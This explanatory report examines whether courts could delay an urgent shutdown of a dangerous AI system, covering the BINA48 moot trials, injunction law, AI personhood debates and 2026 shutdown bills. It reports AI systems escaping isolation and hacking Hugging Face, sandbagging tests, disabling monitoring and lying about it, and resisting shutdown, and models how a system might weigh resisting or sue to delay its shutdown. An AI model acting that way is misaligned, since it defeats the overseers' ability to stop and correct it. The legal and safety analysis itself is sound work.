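# Could courts delay the urgent shutdown of a dangerous AI system?

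## What a shutdown is and how a court could hold one up

Shutting down an AI system means stopping it from running while keeping its weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, so that somebody can restart it later. A developer may do this by choice or on a government's orders. In either case, a person or company that wants the system to keep running can ask a court to forbid the shutdown until a judge has heard the arguments. Even a suit that eventually fails might do harm if it delays the shutdown of a dangerous system for too long. Lawyers argued a similar case more than twenty years ago, in two mock hearings about a fictional computer.

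### The BINA48 hearings

*Plaintiff's Brief* (Rothblatt, 2006) sets out a fictional scenario involving BINA48, a computer that answered customer-service calls for the Exabit Corporation. Exabit plans to disconnect BINA48 and change its hardware and software so that it will no longer have the same personality. BINA48 emails several lawyers for help. It can pay them because it has earned more than $10,000 by answering questions online.

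The first hearing took place on September 16, 2003, at a meeting of the International Bar Association in San Francisco. Counsel for BINA48 asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep the machine on until the court decided the case. They pleaded battery, intentional infliction of emotional distress and animal cruelty as alternatives. They argued that the harm was imminent, that money could not make up for lost awareness, and that Exabit would lose little by waiting because BINA48 was still doing its job. The presiding judge, Joseph McMenamin, refused because no legislature had given a computer standing, the right to bring a claim, and he doubted that a court could create it alone. But he then stayed, or suspended, the order so that counsel could appeal.

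The two sides agree on this outcome. Fonseca-Klein (2006), who later argued for Exabit, quotes the same refusal and stay, and Natale (2007), introducing another mock case in which BINA48 was the defendant, also quotes the refusal. By Rothblatt's account, the stay in effect gave the computer what it had asked for. This is legally odd, because a refusal does not order anyone to do anything. Suspending it would leave a real owner as free to shut the computer down as before. Counsel in a real case would have to ask for an injunction pending appeal, a separate order that a judge who has just ruled against them may well decline to grant. The moot court skipped that step. In the script, the machine stayed on during the fictional appeals, and the California Supreme Court turned it down in 2005, more than a year after the machine had lost.

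BINA48 next moved its program and memory to a second Exabit computer, in Florida, and sued there. Terasem Movement, an organization that Rothblatt co-founded, staged this second hearing in Melbourne, Florida, on December 10, 2005. Rothblatt, now acting for the computer, relied on the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans slavery, and the Fourteenth, which guarantees due process and equal protection. Fonseca-Klein answered that Exabit had designed and built BINA48 and held the patents on it, and that no statute or court had ever treated such a machine as a person or citizen. Exabit also disputed the plaintiff's claim that Terasem and three of its members had incorporated BINA48 under Florida law that year, which would have made it a legal person like any other corporation.

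The two moot court judges disagreed. David Silverman would have denied standing until voters changed their minds about conscious machines and the law changed accordingly. Anthony Dutton would have granted the injunction, reasoning that nobody could be sure whether BINA48 was conscious. The petition failed, with an instruction to send the question to an appeals court.

Dutton's losing opinion bears most on dangerous systems because it had an exception. If Exabit had evidence that BINA48 was breaking the law or deliberately harming the business, the company could ask the court to permit a temporary shut-off, at a time to be agreed. The owner would need a judge's permission before shutting down a system that showed signs of danger. That may be tolerable with a customer-service machine, but it would be a very bad arrangement with a system in the middle of a cyberattack.

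Neither ruling is binding, and the facts favored the plaintiff because BINA48 was harmless and useful and Exabit faced no emergency.

### Four acts that go by one name

A disconnected machine can run again, but one whose owner has overwritten its software may be gone for good. BINA48's lawyers wanted to prevent both disconnection and alteration, as though the two were much the same. "Shutting down" an AI system can now refer to at least four acts, and a court order against one does not necessarily cover the others.

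The mildest act is cutting off some users. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department directed the developer Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, which is the second act, withdrawal from service. It then trained a classifier to block the bypass method and restored access in stages, ending with a worldwide relaunch on July 1. Developers can therefore undo both acts, as Anthropic did in under three weeks, but customers cannot recover the time they lost.

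A model that has been withdrawn from the market may still be running inside the company that made it. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents built on OpenAI's models were supposed to be working in isolation during an internal test. They found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Withdrawing every OpenAI product from the public would not have affected these agents. Stopping them would have required the third act, stopping every running copy.

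An AI model only produces output. Conventional software turns that output into actions, using passwords and digital keys to access accounts and services. Whoever controls the software can shut the system down by ending the process, revoking the keys or cutting the connection, but several parties usually share that control. Perez points out that the developer, the business using the system and the cloud company hosting it can each stop part of it, but none can stop all of it, and that scheduled tasks and instructions already sent remain after a system is halted. The developer can later restart the model from its weights, but whatever an individual copy had in its working memory is lost unless somebody saved it.

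Deletion, the fourth act, destroys the weights and can't be reversed unless another copy of them survives. It is an established legal remedy. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete models it had built from its users' pictures. Deletion is rarely necessary in an emergency, because stopping the running copies removes the immediate danger and the developer can keep the weights in storage. A judge could therefore forbid deletion but still let the developer shut the system down. If AI systems have interests that the law should protect, a reversible shutdown would also infringe them less than deletion would.

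### Who decides, and whom the plaintiff sues

A plaintiff who wants to stop a developer from shutting down its own system has to sue a private company, so the claim must rest on a duty that a private company can violate, such as a contract to provide the service. Most rights in the US Constitution restrain only the government. The Thirteenth Amendment also restrains private parties, which in theory makes it the stronger half of Rothblatt's constitutional argument against Exabit.

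When a government orders the shutdown, any lawsuit would challenge that order, and the developer may be the one who sues. Agencies in many fields can issue such orders without asking a judge first. Courts can review the orders afterward and sometimes overturn them. In 2010, a federal court in Louisiana blocked the Department of the Interior's six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, imposed after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The directive of June 2026 would have been harder to challenge. Anthropic objected publicly but complied, and Perez notes that the government neither published the text nor stated its legal basis.

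Some cases fall between the two settings. Also in June 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, under protest and on the basis of voluntary agreements. After a request like this, a court has no official decision to suspend, and a plaintiff would have to sue the company over what was formally its own choice.

### What a judge can order

An interim order keeps things as they are until the court decides the case. The quickest kind is the temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency measure that a judge can grant before hearing the other side. A preliminary injunction follows a hearing and lasts until the court decides the case. A stay suspends another court's order or an official decision while it is being reviewed, so it suits a challenge to a government directive better than a challenge to a company's own choice.

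Before granting a preliminary injunction, an American federal judge weighs four things: how likely the plaintiff is to win the case, whether the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, how that harm compares with the harm the order would do to the other side, and whether the order would be in the public interest. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over Navy sonar exercises, the Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough.

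The weighing comes out very differently when the system is dangerous. BINA48's lawyers could say that Exabit lost nothing by waiting. A developer that feared a catastrophe would say that waiting was dangerous, and the public interest would be on its side if it could quickly show the danger to a judge with no technical training. That might be hard. Perez cites experiments in which models deliberately failed tests of their abilities, or disabled their own monitoring and then denied it, so the evidence for a shutdown may be incomplete when the developer needs it.

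Habeas corpus requires whoever is confining someone to justify the confinement to a judge. Lawyers have used it in most of the cases that seek legal personhood (the ability to hold rights and duties) for animals. It fits an AI shutdown awkwardly because the usual remedy is release, whereas lawyers for an AI system would want its owner to keep running it.

A plaintiff needs standing to use any of these tools. In federal court, that means a concrete injury to a legally protected interest, caused by the defendant, that a court order could remedy. BINA48 failed to establish standing in both hearings, though that result might change. Forrest (2024), in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, describes how American law has repeatedly changed who or what counts as a legal person, and expects parties to ask judges to define the limits of personhood for AI. Forrest, a former federal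 judge, also thinks that if nobody can tell whether an AI system is sentient, the ethical question should be resolved in the AI's favor, which is close to Dutton's reason for granting the injunction. A human customer who would lose money in the shutdown can claim an injury without raising the question of AI personhood or sentience.

### When a delay is long enough to matter

A court can delay a developer by a week without making anybody less safe. In this report, a meaningful delay is one that lasts longer than the time between the decision to shut the system down and the point at which a shutdown would no longer prevent the serious harm.

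Suppose a system is breaking into online accounts. It controls 100 of them when its developer decides to shut it down, and the developer can repair the damage as long as the total stays below 10,000. A court then forbids the shutdown for ten days. The figures are invented, and the rows differ only in how fast the total grows.

| Danger grows over | Accounts taken over double every | Time until 10,000 | State of things after the ten-day order |
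|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Hour | Under 7 hours | Past the limit since the first day |
| Weeks | 3 days | About 20 days | About 1,000 accounts |
| Months | 30 days | About 6½ months | About 126 accounts |

The order decides the outcome in the top row, as even a one-day order would, and hardly matters in the bottom row. In the middle row, ten days is not a meaningful delay, but it uses up half of the available time, and a second order of the same length would use up the rest. A restraining order often serves as a bridge to a preliminary injunction, and either can lead to an appeal, so the growth of the danger should be compared with the total delay rather than the length of the first order.

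Delays outside court also use up the time available for a shutdown. In the July 2026 incident, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI didn't trace it to its own agents until four days later. In the case in the top row of the table, taking four days to find out which system to switch off would be fatal even without a lawsuit.

Perez judges that courts are least equipped to deal with a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act. Perez is writing about using courts to stop a system, but the same slowness hampers a plaintiff who wants to keep one running. The plaintiff has to hear of the shutdown, draft a claim and find a judge, and even a quick interim order takes hours or days. According to an Axios headline, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable in June 2026. If a developer acts without warning, the shutdown will usually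 be over before anyone has filed a claim. The plaintiff can then only ask for an order to restart the system, and American judges are more reluctant to order a change than to preserve the status quo. So when danger grows over hours, the main risk from litigation comes where the plaintiff had warning, for instance because the developer announced a date, or where an order from an earlier dispute over the same system is already in force.

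Even then, the order works only if whoever can switch the system off obeys it. In federal court, an injunction binds the parties, their staff and agents, and others who knowingly act with them. A developer convinced that disaster was hours away could shut the system down anyway and face punishment for contempt of court later. Outsiders defending themselves would remain free to act. Hugging Face, for example, needed nobody's permission to remove OpenAI's agents from its own machines.

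If a system has already copied its weights to computers its developer does not control, neither a shutdown by the developer nor a court order forbidding it will affect those copies. BINA48's move to Florida was a milder case because Exabit also owned the second computer, but Fonseca-Klein still complained that it was unclear where the machine was.

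## Would rights for AI systems block the off switch?

BINA48 lost both its hearings because no law gave a computer rights. Several well-known figures in AI want the law to stay that way, partly because they think a system with rights would be harder to switch off. The legal scholar Heather Alexander and the philosopher Jonathan Simon replied in November 2026 that American law would permit a shutdown even if the system counted as a person.

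### The warnings

Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, criticized demands for AI rights in an interview with the *Guardian* in December 2025. According to Landymore's *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation*, Bengio argues that some advanced models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that if they also had rights, they might turn on humans before anyone could shut them down. The conflict could also arise in ordinary business. Bengio told the World Economic Forum that developers will almost certainly want to shut down old systems to make room for better ones, but that "almost every entity wants to preserve itself."

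At the forum's January 2026 meeting in Davos, the physicist Max Tegmark and the historian Yuval Noah Harari both spoke against AI personhood. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) quotes Tegmark as saying that granting robots rights would be "the dumbest thing we have ever done in human history". Harari feared successful corporations with no human behind them, which could lobby politicians and sue people. In another Davos session, he compared AI systems to immigrants and urged leaders to decide soon whether to recognize them as legal persons who could file lawsuits (Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026).

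Brakel writes for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that Tegmark chairs. He expects AI systems with rights to sue over "even modest safeguards", such as a rule requiring companies to label AI-generated content, and to win some of those cases.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, worries more about how a system would behave if it believed it had rights. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, argues that personhood would make AI "much harder" to contain, and that controlling a system that felt entitled to rights "may well be impossible". Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, reports that Suleyman has since said evidence of consciousness would change his mind about rights, though he would prefer that nobody built a conscious system.

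Bengio and Suleyman signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with more than 900 other people. It calls for powerful systems to have an off switch that operators can use promptly. Under a different heading, it also calls for a ban on AI personhood, but it doesn't connect the two demands. In the text that the Future of Life Institute (2026) published, signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles.

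Of these critics, only Harari and Brakel mention courts, and Brakel's example is a labeling rule. None of them makes the full argument that a court would delay an urgent shutdown, so it has to be assembled from their separate points.

### How a right could buy time

If the law recognized that an AI system has an interest in continuing to run, BINA48's standing problem would disappear, because the shutdown itself would be the injury. The system's lawyers could also show irreparable harm more easily, because American courts often presume such harm when someone is about to lose a constitutional right. Irreparable harm is one of four factors a judge weighs before granting a preliminary injunction, and the developer could still win on the other three. But it might have only hours to prove the danger to a judge who was afraid of ending a person's existence by mistake. American courts sometimes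 halt executions at the last minute for a similar reason, since an execution is irreversible.

The system could delay its shutdown by suing, even if it eventually lost the case. If the danger was growing over hours, as in the top row of the table above, getting the suit dismissed a week later would be too late to help the developer.

An AI system that could read its operator's messages might also have a petition ready before anyone had decided to switch it off. Brakel points out that developers can make thousands or millions of near-identical copies of an AI system overnight, all with essentially the same interests. If each copy had its own right to continue, each could file its own suit, and a ruling against one would not automatically bind the rest.

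### Alexander and Simon's reply

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) respond to Bengio, Harari, Suleyman and Tegmark by name. They do not want rights for today's systems, and they do not urge anyone to build a system that would deserve them. They write that a ban on building one may well be the best plan, but that somebody should prepare in case it fails. Under any version of AI rights they would consider, humans keep their rights to life and security, which treaties oblige states to protect. A court would therefore have to balance those rights against the AI system's.

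Alexander and Simon conclude that an AI system with a corporation's legal status would raise no off-switch problem. A corporation is a legal person because a state made it one, and the state's power to dissolve it already serves as an off switch. The newsletter Future of Citizenship had drawn the same contrast between corporations and humans in *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood*, a reply to Harari. It described corporate personality as a fiction that courts can take away at any time, and said that a human being is a person in a stronger sense. On this view, the conflict arises only if the law recognizes AI systems as natural persons, the category that humans belong to.

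This is the weakest step in the reply, at least on the question of delay. Alexander and Simon quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that dissolving a corporation requires "an appropriate process", which takes time. Dissolution also doesn't stop any computers. Until it is complete, the corporation can rent servers, hire lawyers and ask for injunctions like any other. Companies persuaded a court to block the 2010 drilling moratorium.

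AI systems may also be more likely to gain personhood as corporations than as natural persons. Brakel reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in June 2026. Natural personhood looks much further off, at least in the United States, where several states have passed laws against AI personhood. In a June 2026 poll of registered voters that Brakel cites, 77% said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

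Alexander and Simon would set a demanding standard for natural personhood. An AI system might have to reason, act autonomously, keep one identity over time and be sentient or conscious. They would also expect it to be reliably inclined to act morally and able to keep its promises. They think no current system qualifies. A system that nobody could align with human values would probably never qualify, so its operators could switch it off without infringing any rights.

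That is reassuring as long as the assessment is right and stays right. A dangerous system might have fooled its assessors, or changed after they approved it. Alexander and Simon hold that a state cannot unmake a natural person, so a system that became dangerous after recognition would presumably keep its rights. An emergency procedure would have to deal with this kind of system.

Their argument rests mostly on the difference between an off switch, which pauses a system, and a kill switch, which deletes it. They suppose that an AI person would have a right to "continuity of existence", comparable to a human's right to life, that would protect it from permanent deletion. They argue that a shutdown doesn't violate this right if it saves both the weights and the system's current state, because the same system can later resume where it stopped. Such a shutdown restricts only the system's liberty,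 and governments routinely restrict people's liberty. They compare the shutdown to dreamless sleep, except that a human sleeper still ages. Courts that balance rights look for the least restrictive measure that achieves the goal. If a temporary shutdown can prevent a catastrophe, it easily passes that test, but deletion might not.

If the operator saves the system's state, a shutdown is much less like an execution than deletion is. But saving the state is hardest in an emergency. If the state was lost, the system's lawyers could call an abrupt shutdown a killing, especially if the law treated each running copy as a separate person. Alexander and Simon acknowledge that nobody has settled how to count the entities associated with a language model. They also mention, without endorsing it, the idea that continuity of existence might include a right to the energy a system needs. A system with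 that right could object to any shutdown, even one that saved its state.

### Confinement first, hearing afterward

Governments already confine people who have committed no crime, and in an emergency they can do so before a hearing. Alexander and Simon's main examples are quarantine and the involuntary commitment of people whose mental illness makes them dangerous.

The cases they cite include *Barmore v. Robertson* (1922), in which the Illinois Supreme Court refused to release a typhoid carrier from quarantine in her own home, though she was not ill herself. Plaintiffs sometimes win. In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Sweden had wrongly isolated a man with HIV without first considering milder measures. The ruling came ten years after the first isolation order. When confinement comes first, slow courts harm the person confined. If AI shutdowns worked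 the same way, a long case would keep the system off for longer without endangering the public.

How much procedure the US Constitution requires before the government takes something away usually depends on a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits on the strength of written reports, and he argued that it owed him a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed after weighing three factors:

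- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and how much additional safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the burden that additional safeguards would impose

Alexander and Simon list these factors in a footnote but do not apply them one by one. Applying each one to an AI system mostly supports their conclusion.

If a shutdown is reversible, a later decision can largely restore the private interest. Eldridge would have received back payments if he had won at a later hearing, and the Court knew that the result might take more than a year. An operator can likewise restart a system that wins its hearing, although the system will have lost the time and perhaps some customers. Deletion would leave nothing to restore, so the private interest would weigh strongly in favor of a hearing first.

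The risk of a mistake is probably higher than it was in Eldridge's case, which depended on routine medical reports. Tests for dangerous behavior in AI are much less mature, and a cautious monitor would raise false alarms. But a judge with one afternoon to study the evidence would not catch many of them, and advance notice would give a dangerous system time to copy itself or destroy records. After the shutdown, experts could examine the stored system without hurrying. The risk of error is therefore a good reason to hold a thorough hearing soon after the shutdown rather than before it.

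The government's interest in preventing a catastrophe is extremely strong. The harm from delaying a shutdown to hold a hearing depends on how fast the danger is growing, so the test would tend to require a prior hearing only where there was time for one. The court would have to trust the government's estimate of that speed, and the system's lawyers would certainly dispute it.

The longer a suspension lasted, the more the government would have to prove. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), another case Alexander and Simon cite, the Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence before a state could commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely.

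None of this directly helps a developer that wants to switch off its own system. *Mathews* sets requirements for the government, and the powers of quarantine and commitment belong to public authorities. A private company has no general power to confine a person it considers dangerous. If AI systems became natural persons, lawmakers would have to give developers such a power or find a public official who could act as quickly as a developer could.

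### What happens while the courts decide

Alexander and Simon make a good case that a court should eventually permit a shutdown, but that doesn't settle how long the court would take or whether the system would keep running in the meantime. Eldridge's case suggests the delay could be long. The government stopped his benefits in 1972, a district court ruled for him in 1973, and an appeals court agreed in 1974. Only in 1976, more than three years after the benefits stopped, did the Supreme Court reverse those rulings and hold that the government could stop benefits before a hearing. Courts would have even less precedent to guide them in the first case about switching off an AI person. A judge who had to rule on a temporary restraining order that same day might keep the system on simply to allow time to consider the case.

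Alexander and Simon propose a procedure that would avoid this. A trusted AI without personhood would monitor AI persons and disable any that showed certain signs of danger. AI persons would promise to report themselves if they noticed dangerous goals developing. While the system was off, a board of humans and AI persons would review the case, and an agent the system had chosen in advance would speak for it. The board would either restore the system or keep it suspended, and its decision could be appealed. Retraining might take the place of psychiatric treatment. If the system had already done serious harm, there would be a trial with a higher burden of proof.

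In their reply to Bengio, they suggest using Scientist AI, a design from his own organization, LawZero, as the monitor. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a system that makes honest predictions without bias toward any outcome.

Under this procedure, delay would be much less dangerous, because the system would stay off during a slow review. But neither the board nor the government register of agents exists, and Alexander and Simon call the scenario speculative. They would also allow challenges to the arrangement in the ordinary courts, and they do not say whether a judge could forbid a shutdown, or order a restart, before the board had finished. To answer the critics, lawmakers would have to settle this in advance.

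They would also need to plan for a large number of reviews. If each of the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident had been a person, the board would have had to give each one a review. Those agents would not have met Alexander and Simon's criteria, but a later generation might.

More simply, a legislature could recognize AI systems as legal persons and, in the same statute, bar courts from delaying a shutdown that keeps the weights. Forrest observes that legal persons in the United States have never all had the same rights, and thinks there are good reasons to limit those of a sentient AI, such as its freedom of speech. The bar could be challenged if judges decided that AI persons had constitutional rights, but it would be much clearer than leaving each judge to improvise.

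### Deletion and the cost of storage

Alexander and Simon take their main practical example from Anthropic. In November 2025, the company committed to preserving, for at least as long as it exists, the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house. Alexander and Simon take this as evidence that a developer can feasibly keep a system instead of deleting it. Anthropic adopted the policy partly out of concern for the models' welfare. The policy also mentions "shutdown-avoidant behaviors" in advanced models, according to *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

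Anthropic also interviewed Claude Opus 3 about its preferences after retiring the model in early 2026, and gave it a blog. Suleyman cites this as a sign that the company already treats its models as though they had interests to protect.

But an orderly retirement is a much easier case than an emergency. The commitment covers weights, while Alexander and Simon's off switch must also preserve the state of the running system. The commitment is also a voluntary policy that the company can change, so it is much weaker than a legal right.

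Alexander and Simon concede that rights would make deletion harder. A permanent suspension would amount to deletion, so the government might have to justify the suspension again at every review and show that no new technique could make the system safe. It might also have to pay for research on such techniques. Every review would give a dangerous system another chance to win its release, and a thief could steal the stored weights in the meantime. Alexander and Simon accept what they call "a modicum of risk" from each such system.

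That tradeoff is reasonable in an emergency but less attractive over decades, because one wrong decision by a review board could undo the precaution.

### Would a promise of restart reduce resistance?

Researchers who study off switches worry less about legal permission to shut a system down than about whether a capable system would let anyone do it. Alexander and Simon argue that rights could help, because a system will have less reason to resist a shutdown if the law guarantees that the shutdown is temporary, reversible and subject to review. If they are right, a country that gave AI systems rights might find them easier to switch off, even though each shutdown would involve more paperwork.

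They develop the claim in a companion paper and base it on the off-switch game, a mathematical model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. In the original game, a robot can take some action at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. The robot's only aim is to do what is good for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. Suppose that its action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the human. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, the same as switching off. Waiting is worth 5 on average, because a rational human will allow the good action and stop the bad one. The robot therefore does best by letting the human control the off switch.

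This robot loses nothing by being off. Alexander and Simon have in mind a system that does, so they need a different calculation. A simple version might run as follows. Let *V* be what the system would lose if its operator deleted it, *L* what it would lose in a temporary shutdown, and *p* the probability, in its own estimate, that the operator will keep a promise to restart it. By accepting the shutdown, it expects to lose

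*pL* + (1 − *p*)*V*

and it will resist if resisting would cost it less than that. Take *V* as 100, *L* as 2 and the cost of resisting as 20, all invented numbers. A system that expects deletion stands to lose 100, so it resists. If it is 90% sure of a restart, its expected loss falls to 11.8 and it accepts. At 80% the loss is 21.6 and it resists again. The promise has to be very credible, which is Alexander and Simon's reason for wanting it in law.

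The calculation also holds only if the system cares about its own future and can wait. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 may have been different. By Suleyman's account, one of them was to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and a promise of restart offers little to an agent that is willing to sacrifice itself. It also offers little to a system with a task to finish tonight, which would lose almost as much from a month's pause as from deletion. Alexander and Simon cite a 2025 paper by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish whose title, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, points to the same motive.

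Further work by the same researchers is more favorable to the idea. Models resisted more often when they were told in their instructions that they would never run again. This is some evidence that permanence affects how models behave, although a sentence in a prompt is very different from a legal guarantee.

Suleyman expects rights to have the opposite effect. He thinks the July agents would have been far more dangerous if they had believed that humans had unfairly imprisoned them. Both predictions could be right about different systems. A promise of restart might calm a system that wants to survive, while the belief that it has rights might give another system a grievance. A developer could promise a restart without granting rights, as Anthropic has partly done by keeping its models' weights.

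## The case for letting courts slow a shutdown

Officials who can switch off a system that millions of people use might do so by mistake, or to punish the company that runs it. Some people therefore want a law that makes the government justify a shutdown. The strictest version would deliberately delay a shutdown until officials had convinced a judge.

### Stopping too much

Perez uses the red stop button beside an escalator to illustrate two possible errors, failing to stop a dangerous machine and stopping one needlessly. In February 2026, a man's clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders walked past the button for more than twenty minutes, and he died ten days later. But anyone can press the button for no reason, and the halt can injure people too.

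The order that took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 may have been unnecessary. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds a plausible legal basis for the order but calls the facts murky. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. Just Security, a law and policy site, could not see why the government had singled out Anthropic's models.

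Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department adviser, concludes that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must give it "meaningful standards and a defined process". He is arguing for a statute and does not say that a judge should approve each shutdown in advance.

Anthropic took a similar position at the time. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published days before the order, called for legal authority to block dangerous deployments, with rules to prevent government overreach. When the order came, the company still accepted that the government should have that power, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted by Perez).

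Anthropic had its own reasons to fear government overreach. In February and March 2026, the Trump administration had labeled the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". The judge found that the label was retaliation for public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

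But judges disagree about this. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals court sided with the Pentagon in a related case. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The label also did not shut down any model. Still, the district court's ruling is the best available evidence that officials might use a security power against a developer for reasons other than security.

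### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court before blocking a model's release or use. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

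These conditions are narrower than Anthropic's earlier definition of the danger. Its Advanced AI Framework (2026) described catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material" and did not require it to be imminent.

The court procedure would also favor the developer. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an independent evaluator had found, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to either of them. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that Anthropic's draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, since the government has to prove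 the risk to win. But judges in ordinary injunction cases must weigh the harm on both sides, while the draft spells out only the harm of blocking the model.

The process could also cause long delays before anyone went to court. An evaluator who discovered an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce. A danger that doubled every hour, like the fastest one in the first section's hacking example, could become impossible to stop before the department knew about it.

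Turning to state courts would not avoid this problem. Hashim reports that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks the draft would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than it is now.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. He called the power to halt a model substantial and said the law should guard against its abuse, but he agreed that the bar for using it must not be so high that the government never does.

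Cimino also said the draft would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place. That is hard to reconcile with the clause that bars other officials from suspending a model. If he is right, the case for the draft is weaker, because an administration that wanted to punish a developer could avoid the judge by sending another letter like the one in June.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, thinks the comparison with workplace safety fails because a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He wants a rule of "take it down first and we argue about it later", with a formal procedure that lets the developer challenge the decision quickly in court.

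Requiring a court order first may differ less than it seems from letting the government act first. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Labor Department must ask a court to stop an imminent danger, but the judge can grant a temporary restraining order of up to five days without notifying the employer. Mowshowitz says this already amounts to taking the hazard down first, "with a fig leaf". If Anthropic rewrote its draft to give judges the same power over AI systems, and a judge was always on call, the government might have to wait only hours.

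The draft is still a discussion text, and Cimino promised to revise the parts that override state law. *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said some congressional offices had asked for the text and that he had not read it. He also listed what the company would support from now on, including mandatory testing, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and controls that slow development when a model is unsafe, according to *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The list doesn't settle whether a judge must approve a stop in advance.

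### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, took the opposite approach in the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Lieu introduced in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. The bill would require the largest developers to maintain the ability to shut down a system that has escaped human control, and it would let the government order them to do so. One supporter quoted by Lieu's office argues that no law currently guarantees that developers have this ability.

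Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, the order would come from the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
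- unintended behavior that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, meaning that the system pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend

Three of these incidents do not require any injury or financial loss, so the Secretary could act before a catastrophe. The bill sets no standard of proof, and the definition of lost control is so broad that an official looking for a pretext could apply it to many ordinary malfunctions.

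In other ways the bill is too narrow. It applies only after an incident has happened, while Anthropic's draft covers future risks. A laboratory test showing that a model could help to build a biological weapon would not by itself be an incident under the bill. Lawyers might also argue about whether the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face counts as one, because OpenAI's test was structured but its agents carried out the attack outside it. The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this definition could exclude a new model that nobody has sold yet, although the Secretary could update it.

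The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the system's weights and confirm that it had complied. Disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request would not suspend the order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, so the company would normally have a decision within a week.

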